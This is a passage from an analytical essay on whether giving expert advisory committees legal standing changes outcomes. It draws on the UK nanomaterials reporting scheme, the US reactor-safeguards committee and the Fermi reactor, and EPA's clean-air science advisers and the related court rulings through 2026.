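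Three organisations had submitted data by the first quarterly report. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, by the American chemicals lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2007), recorded six submissions by April 2007, four from companies and two from universities. Defra expected more at the time, but none arrived in the last quarter of 2007, and it began rewriting its guidance to explain the scheme's purpose (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total was nine in May 2008, after another quarter without submissions (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). It rose to eleven in the seventh quarterly report (CSEP Library, 2009), and the government's final count was 13. Nearly three times as many organisations had replied to the consultation about the scheme as took part in it.

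The best-documented reason is that companies feared rivals could obtain their confidential data through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request documents held by government. Many of the firms were small, and intellectual property might be their only major asset. In early 2007 Defra and the Nanotechnology Industries Association were working on a way for companies to submit data through trade associations, which would remove the companies' names. The Council for Science and Technology thought this would satisfy both sides. But submissions almost stopped later that year, so confidentiality was probably not the whole explanation.

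Companies also had little to gain. A firm that reported a possible hazard might invite regulation or a lawsuit, while a competitor that kept quiet lost nothing. Some firms may have had no safety data to send, given how little toxicology anyone had done. Defra's decision to restate the scheme's purpose after more than a year suggests that others did not understand what Defra wanted. The industry association had told the Council that its members supported the scheme, but this support did not oblige them to take part.

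NIH had faced a similar problem with private companies and recombinant DNA, but those companies wanted official approval for large-scale production in return. Defra offered nothing comparable. The government was spending £90 million on commercialisation and could have made reporting a condition of that support. The Council suggested reserving part of such budgets for safety research, and by 2009 the government's Technology Strategy Board required applicants working with nanomaterials to consider the risks, but neither measure obliged companies to report to Defra.

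The American experience suggests that the trouble was not unique to Britain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a voluntary programme in January 2008. A year later it had received submissions covering less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials it thought were probably in commercial production, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). The campaign group took this as proof that the agency needed to compel disclosure. The Nanotechnology Industries Association, however, lists the programme as "considered successful" after its first year. The agency's later actions support the campaign group's view. EPA (2015) described gaps in the data on production, uses and exposure when it proposed a compulsory rule under powers it already held, and it adopted the rule in 2017.

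### The Royal Commission asks for compulsion

In November 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing advisory body, published *Novel Materials in the Environment*. Like the academies, it had found no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed anyone, but it recommended that Defra make reporting mandatory. It also wanted companies to be legally required to tell the authorities as soon as they had reasonable grounds to suspect that a material was dangerous. A company that complied would gain some immunity from criminal liability if the material later caused problems, which would give it less reason to keep quiet.

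In its June 2009 response the government agreed that early warnings would be "very useful" but rejected the new duty. It also would not promise immunity, because the enforcement authorities decided whether to prosecute. It leaned towards a simpler voluntary reporting scheme and said it would reconsider a mandatory one if industry failed to respond. The Council for Science and Technology had given much the same warning in 2007, before ten of the 13 submissions came in. Britain never introduced a mandatory scheme, and the government abolished the Royal Commission in 2011.

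From 2013 France required anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams a year of a nanomaterial to declare it, and the authorities received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The figure is not directly comparable with Britain's 13, since one French company might file many declarations and distributors had to file as well. But differences in counting cannot explain so wide a gap, which indicates that the British scheme missed most of the companies it was meant to reach.

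### Nine years to one rule and fifteen to another

Britain could not have enacted all of the academies' advice alone, because the European Union wrote the main laws on chemicals and cosmetics. The academies reported at a good moment, while EU governments were still negotiating REACH, the regulation under which companies must register chemicals and supply safety data. Britain held the rotating presidency when ministers reached political agreement on it in December 2005. But REACH came into force in 2007 without specific requirements for nanomaterials. It treated most of them like the ordinary form of the same substance, and it required registration only for quantities of at least one tonne a year. Thomas Swan, a manufacturer in County Durham, was selling carbon nanotubes by the kilogram, too little to require registration. The company kept its nanotube waste in secure storage until the government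 could advise on disposal.

Cosmetics law changed sooner because the EU was already rewriting it. The Cosmetics Regulation of November 2009 requires companies to notify the European Commission six months before they sell most products containing nanomaterials, and to mark those ingredients "nano" on the label. If the Commission has doubts about safety, it asks its scientific committee for an opinion. Nanomaterials used as colourants, preservatives or sunscreen filters need prior authorisation. These rules took effect in July 2013, nine years after the academies' report. The EU amended REACH in 2018 to require specific data on nanoforms, and the changes applied from January 2020, the month Britain left the EU. The amendment kept the one-tonne threshold, although the Royal Commission had asked for a lower one.

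An inventory kept by the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington listed 212 consumer products marketed as nanotechnology in March 2006 and 356 by that November. The list relied on manufacturers' claims, so it included some products that contained no nanomaterials, but it gives an idea of how the market grew while legislators were still debating rules.

### Did the advice fail?

*A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), published by the British group Responsible Nano Forum, collects reflections on the academies' report. On the pessimistic reading, the advice failed because nobody had to act on it. The record on research money supports this, as does the reporting scheme, where both the government and the companies could decline without penalty. REACH is perhaps the clearest example, since ministers had the recommendation and took part in the negotiations, but the law still passed without it.

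Yet other advice was followed even though it had no legal force. Companies cut their waste and avoided using nanoparticles to clean up polluted land. This was easy because production was small and clean-up with nanoparticles was still experimental. The government also readily funded better measurement, which manufacturers wanted too. The lack of legal force mattered most where the advice required ministers to move money or companies to disclose information.

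The academies may have set the terms of the binding rules that came later, but similar ideas were also coming from elsewhere. The Cosmetics Regulation closely resembles their advice in its scientific assessment and its labels. The Council for Science and Technology called the report "highly influential internationally", and Britain went on to chair the international standards committee on nanotechnologies and to take a leading part in the safety work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the European Commission had published its own nanotechnology strategy, which called for early risk assessment, two months before the academies reported. EU scientific committees then examined the testing methods for themselves, and the European Parliament pressed for the nanomaterial clauses in the cosmetics law.

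The later law's resemblance to the advice cannot show which of these sources persuaded the legislators. The drafting history could, if it showed that EU officials or members of the Parliament took wording or reasoning from the British report. Without that, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the academies helped make a set of ideas respectable early and that others with legislative power adopted some of them. This is the slow, conceptual influence that Weiss described, and it did not increase the research budget when the government most needed the results.

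A duty to respond would probably not have changed this, because the government answered the academies in writing in 2005 and the Royal Commission in 2009, and explained its position both times. The Council for Science and Technology thought authority inside government was missing. Its first recommendation in 2007 was to give one department or agency the power to allocate money and make others act.

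## Reactor safety in the United States: a committee before and after it gained a statute

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that advises the American nuclear regulator on reactor safety. It began work in 1953 without a statutory basis, which Congress provided in 1957. Its task hardly changed, so its history shows the same body giving the same kind of advice with and without legal backing. The British nanotechnology case does not allow this comparison.

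The five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors in those years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it both to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from the hazards. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, lists the resulting roles, including promoter, subsidizer, inspector and guarantor of safety. A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run one. The committee's members, part-time consultants from universities, laboratories and industry, examined the plans for power reactors before the commissioners decided. But the AEC controlled what the committee reviewed and who read its reports.

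### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi. *Controlling the Atom*, by Mazuzan and Walker (1984), two historians on the regulator's staff, gives the fullest account of what followed.

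The design was a fast breeder. In most reactors, water slows down the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder leaves them fast and uses the spare ones to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so that it makes at least as much fuel as it consumes. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn in air and explode on contact with water. The nearest it had to a forerunner was a small government reactor in Idaho, whose core had partly melted during an experiment in November 1955. Engineers want the nuclear reaction to slow down as the fuel gets hotter, because the reactor then partly corrects itself. Under some conditions, the reaction in the Idaho reactor had sped up instead.

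The committee sent its conclusions to the AEC on 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts or calculations showing that the Fermi reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but it had too little information to assure the AEC that the plant could run there without danger to the public. It wanted proof that the design could not have the Idaho fault. It also wanted evidence that the containment building would hold if the core melted and the fuel fell together and restarted the reaction. Even if the AEC expanded its research, the committee could not say whether it would have the answers before the company planned to start the reactor.

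Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the review, was about 95% confident that the experiments would settle the matter, but some other members put the likelihood as low as 50%. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the national programme justified. That is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on the commissioners being answerable for their decision, and for several weeks almost nobody outside the AEC knew they had a decision to make.

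### Disclosure and the permit

The company was the exception, because an AEC official gave it a copy of the letter in mid-June. Congress learned of the letter by accident. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was defending his budget before a House subcommittee whose chairman complained that private industry was making no progress. Strauss answered that the Detroit company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who wanted more money for research, read the committee's conclusions into the record. He also went to see Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress.

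Anderson asked for the full letter. The other commissioners regarded it as an internal document and feared that releasing it would make it harder to overrule their advisers in future. In July they sent it to him but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", and he returned it. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused.

In early August the commissioners voted 3–1 for the permit, with Murray against. Their staff agreed with the committee about which problems remained unsolved but was more hopeful of solving them. The company had meanwhile amended its application and promised many of the tests the committee wanted. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but he thought the chances of success were good and that waiting might delay an important programme. The commissioners called the permit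 "conditional" at his urging. They rejected Murray's request that the press release mention the split vote.

Before any law required the AEC to seek the committee's advice, that advice had already led to a programme of tests and an explicit warning that the company might never receive an operating licence. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. Walker and Wellock (2010) are more critical, concluding in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the AEC's wish for an advanced plant outweighed the committee's reservations. Both judgements fit the record. The committee had never told the AEC to refuse the permit, but the AEC let construction begin before it had the answers it was relying on.

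Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, and Representative Chet Holifield called Strauss reckless and arrogant. Their anger was partly political. Both were Democrats who wanted the government to build reactors itself, the House had just narrowly defeated a bill to that effect, and Anderson and Strauss disliked each other. Anderson and Holifield also encouraged three trade unions to challenge the permit. The AEC released the letter in October, after the commissioners learned that the company had had it since June, and admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake. In 1957 the Joint Committee declined to authorise money for the AEC's contract with the company and instead approved $1.5 million for breeder research in the AEC's own laboratories, which was close to what the safety committee had wanted.

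### What the 1957 law changed

In March 1957 Anderson introduced a bill to make the committee permanent and require it to review every application for a power or test reactor. The bill also required that the committee's reports be published and that each application get a public hearing. The AEC opposed all of this. One commissioner thought good scientists would refuse to serve if their views might become public, and the official in charge of licensing expected the reports to become less candid. The general manager, Kenneth Fields, had argued that the reports of a purely advisory body should stay private, and that Congress should establish the committee by law if its opinion was in effect going to decide cases.

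Anderson attached his proposals to a bill that the AEC badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and manufacturers threatened to leave the business unless the government insured them beyond that. The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed in September 1957, added $500 million of government cover and included Anderson's reforms.

| | Before 1957 | Under the 1957 law |
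|---|---|---|
| Existence | The AEC could abolish the committee | Only Congress can abolish it |
| Review of applications | At the AEC's discretion; in December 1956 it approved steps towards permits for two small reactors without a review | Compulsory for power and test reactors |
| Reports on applications | The AEC could withhold them | Public, apart from classified material |
| Effect on the decision | The AEC could disagree | The AEC could still disagree |

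The statute created two of the duties described earlier, a duty to consult the committee and a duty to publish its advice. Holifield proposed an amendment that would have barred the AEC from licensing any reactor on which the committee had reported unfavourably, but the House overwhelmingly rejected it. The law also did not require the AEC to explain its decision when it departed from the committee's view.

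The fear that publication would make the committee less frank is hard to test, because published letters cannot show which doubts members chose to leave out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over nuclear safety when Congress broke up the AEC in the mid-1970s, collected more than 1,000 of the committee's reports from 1957 to 1984 in *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985). In the foreword, the committee's chairman, David Ward, writes that it approved the country's nuclear plants "often with caveats". He regards a few reports as landmarks, a few as unwise and most as mundane. The caveats show that members continued to express doubts in public, but at least one important letter from the 1960s was never sent.

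### The courts and the accident

The three unions had many members around Detroit and Toledo. They argued that the AEC could not allow construction until it was satisfied that the reactor would be safe, and the committee's letter was central to their case. Hearings and appeals inside the AEC lasted until May 1959, while construction continued. A federal appeals court then ruled 2–1 that the permit was illegal.

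The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians*. The majority held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. To issue a construction permit, the AEC needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site. It could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to run the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that by then the company would have spent millions and the momentum would be on its side rather than the public's.

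The justices did not consider whether the committee or the AEC had been right about the reactor. The Act left that judgement to the AEC, and no provision required it to give reasons for overriding the committee's doubts. Publication of the committee's advice had allowed outsiders to bring a case, but it gave them no legal standard under which the advice counted.

The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a piece of zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked sodium flow to part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Operators shut the reactor down, the containment held, and there was no abnormal release of radioactivity outside the plant. Repairs took almost four years, and the owners closed the reactor permanently in 1972.

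The accident involved a fault the committee had not foreseen, so it does not prove that the committee was right. In 1956 its members worried about unstable reactivity and about what molten fuel might do, and nobody mentioned a loose plate. But Brooks wrote that summer that untried reactors produce surprises, many of them in apparently trivial details, and that the main purpose of a prototype is to find them. That was a good argument for building a prototype somewhere remote, and the accident supports it. The AEC's supporters, however, could point out that the containment had worked.

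### Reactors near cities

Two later disputes give a better idea of what the statute achieved, since the committee now had its new position. One concerned how close to a city a company could build. In 1948 the AEC's first safety panel had worked out a rule of thumb for the distance between a reactor and the nearest residents:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

*R* is the radius of the empty zone in miles, and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The panel assumed that half the radioactive material would escape in a cloud, with no containment building to stop it. A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat (10,000 kilowatts) needed a radius of one mile. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, needed about 17 miles.

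Utilities wanted to build reactors much closer to their customers because long transmission lines are expensive. From the early 1950s designers enclosed reactors in steel or concrete, and the AEC came to accept such safeguards as a partial substitute for distance. It adopted interim siting criteria in 1962. That December Consolidated Edison applied to build a large reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. The committee and the AEC's staff pressed the company on whether any safeguards could make up for a site in the middle of New York, and the company withdrew its application in January 1964. In 1967 the committee and staff also resisted a plan to build at Burlington, New Jersey, up the Delaware River from Philadelphia. The utility built at Salem instead, in open country farther downstream.

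Cautious advice prevailed at both Ravenswood and Burlington, but the new legal duties played at most an indirect part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's compilation lists no committee report on either plant. The companies gave up during private discussions, before there was formal advice to publish. They knew that they could not avoid the committee and that opponents of the plant could read an unfavourable report, which gave them a good reason to withdraw early. But the staff shared the committee's doubts, so neither case shows what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

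The committee and the AEC disagreed over the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core. In a public letter in November 1965, the committee advised the AEC that a sudden rupture of the vessel was very unlikely but that the containment might not withstand one. As reactors grew larger and moved closer to cities, the committee thought designers should find ways to limit the consequences. The AEC and the industry chose a cheaper remedy, stricter standards for making and inspecting the vessels, and the AEC did not require designs that could survive a rupture.

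### Emergency core cooling

The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the fuel melts. By the mid-1960s manufacturers were selling much bigger reactors, and committee members began to doubt that the containment would hold if those pumps failed. In August 1966 the committee reported on two large plants, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York. It asked for better emergency cooling, and the manufacturers provided it.

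The committee also drafted a general letter recommending that future reactors have some protection even if emergency cooling failed. Its chairman that year was David Okrent, who had briefed members on the Idaho experiments in 1956 as a government physicist. He later said that the commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter and offered to appoint a task force on the problem instead. The committee agreed. The duty to publish did not prevent this, because it covered only reports on licence applications. Ten years earlier, before the committee had a statute, a commissioner had disclosed an awkward letter that the AEC wanted to keep private.

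The task force accepted in 1967 that a melted core could breach the containment, and it concentrated on making emergency cooling more reliable. The committee replied in 1968 that the AEC should also carry out vigorous research into how a core melts, but the AEC gave that work a low priority. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency water ran out through the simulated break instead of reaching the core. The AEC issued interim standards in June 1971 and opened public hearings the following January. During the hearings, which lasted more than a year, some of the AEC's own researchers testified that they doubted the calculations behind the standards. The final rule, at the end of 1973, lowered the maximum allowed temperature for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

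The AEC accepted advice that manufacturers could satisfy by adding equipment to plants already on order, but put off advice that raised the question of whether it should license such large reactors at all. The statute did not visibly change this pattern, which resembles the AEC's handling of the Fermi reactor. The failed tests and the testimony of its own staff put more pressure on the AEC than the committee had in five years. The committee's early warnings still mattered because they had made emergency cooling a subject of research before the tests failed.

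### The order of 2025 and the bill of 2026

Congress made the committee permanent in 1957, but on 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 4(b) required the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, that minimum is reviewing and reporting on new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The NRC may still refer other work to the committee.

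The order shows that a statute can protect a committee's basic duties. A president cannot remove this committee's duties by order, whereas NIH gave up its recombinant DNA committee's review of gene-therapy trials without asking Congress. The protection covers the committee's functions but not its members, and members of other statutory committees have been dismissed. Congress can also end the protection.

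In July 2026 Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced a bill to lower that minimum. As introduced, the House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would have the committee review a licence application only if the NRC specifically asked. The committee could propose other work but could not begin it until the NRC requested it. The NRC would also choose the committee's chair and limit most new members to two four-year terms. Reports on applications would remain public.

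The sponsors argue that conditions have changed since 1957. In *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, Rep. Diana Harshbarger's office argues that compulsory review was essential when the technology was untested and the regulator had few experts of its own. The NRC now has a large technical staff. The office contends that a second review of nearly every application repeats settled work and could delay new kinds of reactor just as companies are bringing them forward. It argues that the committee would do more good by concentrating on novel designs with real safety significance.

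Some of the bill's supporters have direct experience of the committee and value it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform* quotes two of them from a hearing in June 2026. Maria Korsnick, who leads the industry's trade association, called the advisory committee "a needed body" that could focus on new issues without losing its curiosity. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, recalled asking it for a second opinion when the commissioners were struggling with a technical question. He had since taken part in a study based on interviews with more than 35 former commissioners and senior staff, and he thought the committee could work more efficiently without losing its independence. Ward's remark that most of its reports were mundane also supports the sponsors' case.

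Democrats objected that the bill could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo, 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*). It caused the sharpest disagreement of the six nuclear bills before the House energy subcommittee in July, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, on Rep. Scott Peters's website. Harshbarger promised to work on the Democrats' concerns before the full committee voted, so the final text may be less restrictive than her original.

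The committee's history supports the objection on one point. The AEC already had a small, new safety staff in 1956, and it identified the same problems with the Fermi reactor as the committee did. But the staff was more optimistic, and it worked for an agency that wanted the plant built. An outside committee is most useful when the regulator is confident and under pressure to approve. The commissioners in Merrifield's example knew they needed help, and a regulator in that position will probably ask for it under either law. A regulator that is sure of its answer has little reason to invite a public report that might contradict it.

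That does not justify reviewing every routine application. Congress could address most of the sponsors' complaint by letting the committee itself decide which applications to skip. The July text lets the NRC decide instead, even though the committee exists to check the NRC's decisions.

The House passed the bill in the week of 9 November 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*. It would need Senate approval and the president's signature to become law. That week the House also voted to end compulsory hearings on certain licence applications when no affected party asks for one. This change would loosen another of the requirements Anderson attached to the insurance bill in 1957.

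## Air pollution limits: a duty to explain departures from advice

The 1957 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to seek and publish its reactor committee's advice, but not to respond to it. Twenty years later, Congress required EPA to explain any important departure from the advice of the scientists who advise it on air pollution. Opponents of EPA's decision can ask a court to examine the explanation.

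### The committee and the five-year review

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national limits on common pollutants in outdoor air, such as ozone, lead and fine particles. A primary limit must protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety". A secondary limit protects what the Act calls welfare, which includes crops, wildlife, buildings and visibility. EPA must review each limit at least every five years. It often misses this deadline, and campaigners have sued to make it finish its reviews.

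Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to take part in these reviews. The EPA administrator appoints its seven members, who must include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one representative of state air pollution agencies. Seven people cannot cover all the relevant science, so the committee has traditionally relied on panels of extra experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*.

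EPA staff summarise the research and set out the options they think it supports. The advisory committee reviews the drafts and recommends any changes to the limits. The administrator then proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Both the proposal and the final rule must summarise the committee's recommendations and explain any important departure from them. A House committee wrote in 1977 that the advice should go into the record of each rule so that judges could consider it.

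The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting the limits. An administrator who thinks a stricter limit would be too expensive therefore cannot give that as the reason for departing from the advice, and has to argue instead that the evidence is too uncertain or that a weaker limit is safe enough. As a result, some policy disagreements are argued in court as scientific ones.

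### Two departures from advice

EPA rejected the committee's advice on fine particles in 2006 and on ozone in 2008. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed both decisions.

| | Fine particles, annual health limit | Ozone, eight-hour health limit |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's advice | 13–14 micrograms per cubic metre | 60–70 parts per billion |
| EPA's limit | 15 | 75 |
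| Ruling | Sent back to EPA in 2009 | Upheld in 2013 |
| EPA's next limit | 12, in 2012 | 70, in 2015 |

Fine particles are no more than 2.5 micrometres across and come mainly from burning fuel. In 2006 EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre but left the annual limit at 15. It based the annual limit only on studies of long-term exposure, reasoning that the daily limit would protect against short-term harm. The committee had objected to this reasoning before the decision, citing studies of eight Canadian cities, Phoenix, and Santa Clara County in California that found short-term harm where the annual average was below 15. It also pointed out that some cities have fairly dirty air all year but rarely a day above 35, so the daily limit would not help them.

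EPA did not dispute these studies' findings, but replied that it was "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that this explanation was inadequate, especially as EPA had used such studies to set the annual limit in 1997. EPA had also predicted that reducing pollution on the worst days would reduce it on ordinary days, because this had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But its own source attributed the improvement there to controls on other pollutants. The judges also thought EPA had been too quick to discount two studies of reduced lung function in children.

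EPA's staff had also favoured a lower limit, and Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) remarks on how much influence both groups had on the ruling. But the court let EPA disregard a risk assessment on which the committee had partly based its range, because EPA had explained why it considered the underlying assumptions unreliable. The assessment predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under EPA's limits, and perhaps 80% fewer if the annual limit fell to 12. The committee's advice prevailed only where EPA had explained itself badly.

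The judges left the limit of 15 in force while EPA reconsidered it, because cancelling it would have removed the protection it already gave. EPA took almost four years to adopt a limit of 12, which was stricter than the committee had recommended in 2006. By then there was also a new administration and more evidence, so the ruling was not the only reason for the stricter limit.

The ozone case began with a similar disagreement. Ground-level ozone forms when other pollutants react in sunlight, and it can make asthma worse. A panel of 23 scientists, working with the committee, unanimously recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion. EPA instead lowered the limit from 80 to 75. Several states and health groups sued because they thought 75 was too lax, while Mississippi and industry groups sued because they thought it was too strict.

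In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to the health limit. The advisory committee's unanimity helped EPA against Mississippi, because it supported the decision to lower the limit at all. Against the health groups, EPA argued that the evidence of harm became too uncertain below 75 parts per billion. The most direct evidence came from two experiments by William Adams, each with 30 volunteers, which tested exposure at 80 and 60 parts per billion but not in between. At most six volunteers lost a tenth or more of their lung function at the lower level, and one of the committee's own scientists called the amount of data "pitiful".

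The judges still found fault with EPA's explanation, which referred generally to growing uncertainty below 75 and made no specific finding about 70. The D.C. Circuit wrote that EPA's failure to justify its doubts would have been unacceptable if the committee had concluded that harm was likely at 70. But the committee had never made clear whether it expected harm at 70 or simply thought that 70 would leave a sensible margin of safety. EPA must give a sound scientific reason to reject a prediction of harm, because that is a scientific conclusion, but Congress left the size of the safety margin to the administrator as a policy judgement.

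The two rulings are harder to reconcile than this distinction suggests. The committee's advice on particles also combined evidence with a view about how cautious to be, and the 2009 judges did not ask the committee to separate the two. The judges had less need to, because EPA had accepted the committee's facts without adequately explaining why those facts did not matter. In the ozone case, EPA disputed how much the evidence proved, and the committee had admitted some uncertainty.

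EPA did lose on the secondary ozone limit in the same 2013 judgment. It agreed with the committee that plants respond to the ozone they absorb over a whole season, yet it adopted the eight-hour health limit for plants too. It justified this by comparing the health limit with a single seasonal level, which was weaker than any the committee had recommended. EPA never said what level plants needed, and the court held that uncertainty did not excuse it from making that decision, which the Act required.

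The duty to explain does not guarantee that a limit reflects an agency's current view of the science. The Harvard law professor Lazarus (2013) pointed out that Lisa Jackson, who became EPA administrator in 2009, had said the ozone limit was not strict enough when she announced she would reconsider it. EPA dropped the reconsideration in 2011, and the court then upheld the limit based on her predecessor's reasons.

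Jasanoff observed that the label "scientific" carries authority, and here the label now determines how closely judges examine EPA's reasons. The committee adapted in 2014 by telling EPA that the science supported a limit anywhere from 60 to 70 and adding, expressly as policy advice, that EPA should go below 70. EPA chose 70, and the same court upheld that limit in 2019. Separating science from policy makes the rest of a committee's advice easier to ignore, even though it makes the scientific findings harder to reject.

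### Changing the committee without changing the law

A lawyer wrote in Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) that agreement with the committee is "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for surviving judicial review, although the ozone ruling shows that it is not strictly necessary. An administration has no departure to explain if its advisers agree with it, so it has a strong reason to choose advisers who are likely to agree. The Act lets the administrator appoint the members and does not protect them from dismissal.

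In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then EPA's acting administrator, disbanded the panel of about 20 experts that was helping the committee review the particle limits. EPA's reason was that it wanted to finish the review by the end of 2020, and the Act requires only the seven-member committee. The following spring the committee told Wheeler that it lacked some of the expertise it needed, and asked him to restore the panel or appoint a similar one. He gave it a pool of consultants instead. In December 2019 most members advised that the evidence did not justify changing the annual limit of 12, and a year later EPA kept it.

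The disbanded panel had meanwhile met on its own and recommended 8 to 10. President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021. He said he wanted to restore scientific integrity and a fair selection process. He also objected to the loss of the expert panels and to an earlier policy that excluded scientists with EPA grants. He reappointed two of the dismissed members, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. In 2022 all the new members agreed that 12 was too high, and most recommended 8 to 10. EPA adopted 9 in 2024.

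New studies published between the two reviews cannot account for all of the change, because the disbanded panel had recommended the same 8 to 10 in 2019, using the evidence available to the committee that saw no need for a lower limit. The committee's membership therefore probably had a large effect on its advice. Membership also determined whether EPA had a departure to explain, since the agency could keep the limit at 12 in 2020 without going against the majority's advice, although many specialists thought that limit too weak.

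On 28 January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, EPA dismissed the members again, telling them by email that it was "resetting" the committee (Michigan Public, 2025). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that EPA gave no justification. EPA later said it had acted to reverse the politicisation of its advisory committees under Biden. Other departments have used the same power, and in June 2025 the health secretary dismissed the government's entire vaccine advisory committee.

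The seats stayed empty for more than a year. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) named seven new members on 9 March, for terms running to 2028. The chair is Tony Cox, a risk consultant who also led the committee during the 2019 review. Two members work for state agencies in Indiana and Texas. Two work for manufacturers, the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons. The others are a retina specialist and a statistical consultant. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised rigorous and independent advice and said he was giving state regulators a stronger voice.

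*Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the seven is an academic researcher, although academic researchers usually make up most of the committee and many were nominated. EPA's announcement does not make clear who fills the seat reserved for the National Academy of Sciences. Cox belongs to the National Academy of Engineering, a separate body. The Act requires only three particular kinds of member, so an administrator can comply without appointing any specialist in the health effects of the pollutant under review.

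The new committee met on 22 July 2026 and will probably review the limits for lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides next. Former members and two advocacy groups urged it to bring back the specialist panels. In Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026), they argued that the committee exists to give expert opinions, not to represent interested parties. That is a fair reading of most of the Act, but Congress reserved a seat for the state agencies, which have to carry out the limits.

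*Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reported that some of the dismissed advisers are forming their own group to do the committee's work. The group can still get its advice into the record through public comments, and EPA must respond to significant ones. But its advice does not have the status of the official committee's advice, which EPA must summarise and address by name.

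The courts remain a check on EPA even when its advisers agree with it, because every limit needs adequate support in the record. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the particle limit of 9, although EPA had by then disowned the shortened review behind it. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and Shapiro and Burrus argue in *Amicus Brief* that EPA may not revise a limit after looking at only a selection of recent studies. The lawyer at Foley Hoag said repeated overhauls of the committee might lead judges to doubt its objectivity and give its advice less weight. If that happened, an administration would gain less from choosing agreeable advisers, but future committees would also find it harder to hold EPA to the science.

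### The British Climate Change Committee

Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must also explain departures from advice, but they answer mainly to Parliament. The Act created the Climate Change Committee, which recommends carbon budgets, five-year legal caps on the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Ministers must consider the committee's advice before they propose a budget, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget.

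The committee also reports to Parliament every summer on whether the country is on course, and the British government must respond by 15 October to the points it raises, even if ministers have done nothing. The American duty arises only when EPA proposes a rule, so EPA can postpone it by delaying a review.

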